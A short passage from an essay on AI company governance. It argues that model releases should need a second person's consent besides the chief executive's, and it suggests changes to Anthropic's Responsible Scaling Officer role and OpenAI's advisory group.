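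The argument from speed supports giving the chief executive the power to stop work, which is different from the power to proceed over an objection. A company could let the chief executive stop anything immediately but require a second person's consent to proceed. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme works in much the same way. The chief executive would still be accountable for every release and could refuse one for commercial reasons.

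Requiring a second person's consent would cause some needless delays. If only one company adopted the rule, its rivals might gain from those delays, so the rule would work better as a law than as a voluntary policy. The rule would also do no good if the second person depended on the chief executive for pay or promotion.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest to such a second person, since the officer's duties include approving decisions to train or release models. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not protect the officer from dismissal. The board normally receives the risk report after both have approved it. Outside reviewers have up to 30 days to comment, so their criticism may also arrive after the decision. Anthropic could fix much of this by stating that either person's refusal blocks a release and that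 only the board can remove the officer.

OpenAI's advisory group is in a weaker position because the company's leaders can reject its advice. A modest change would be to send any rejected recommendation for delay to the board's safety committee and hold the release until the committee has heard from the people who objected.
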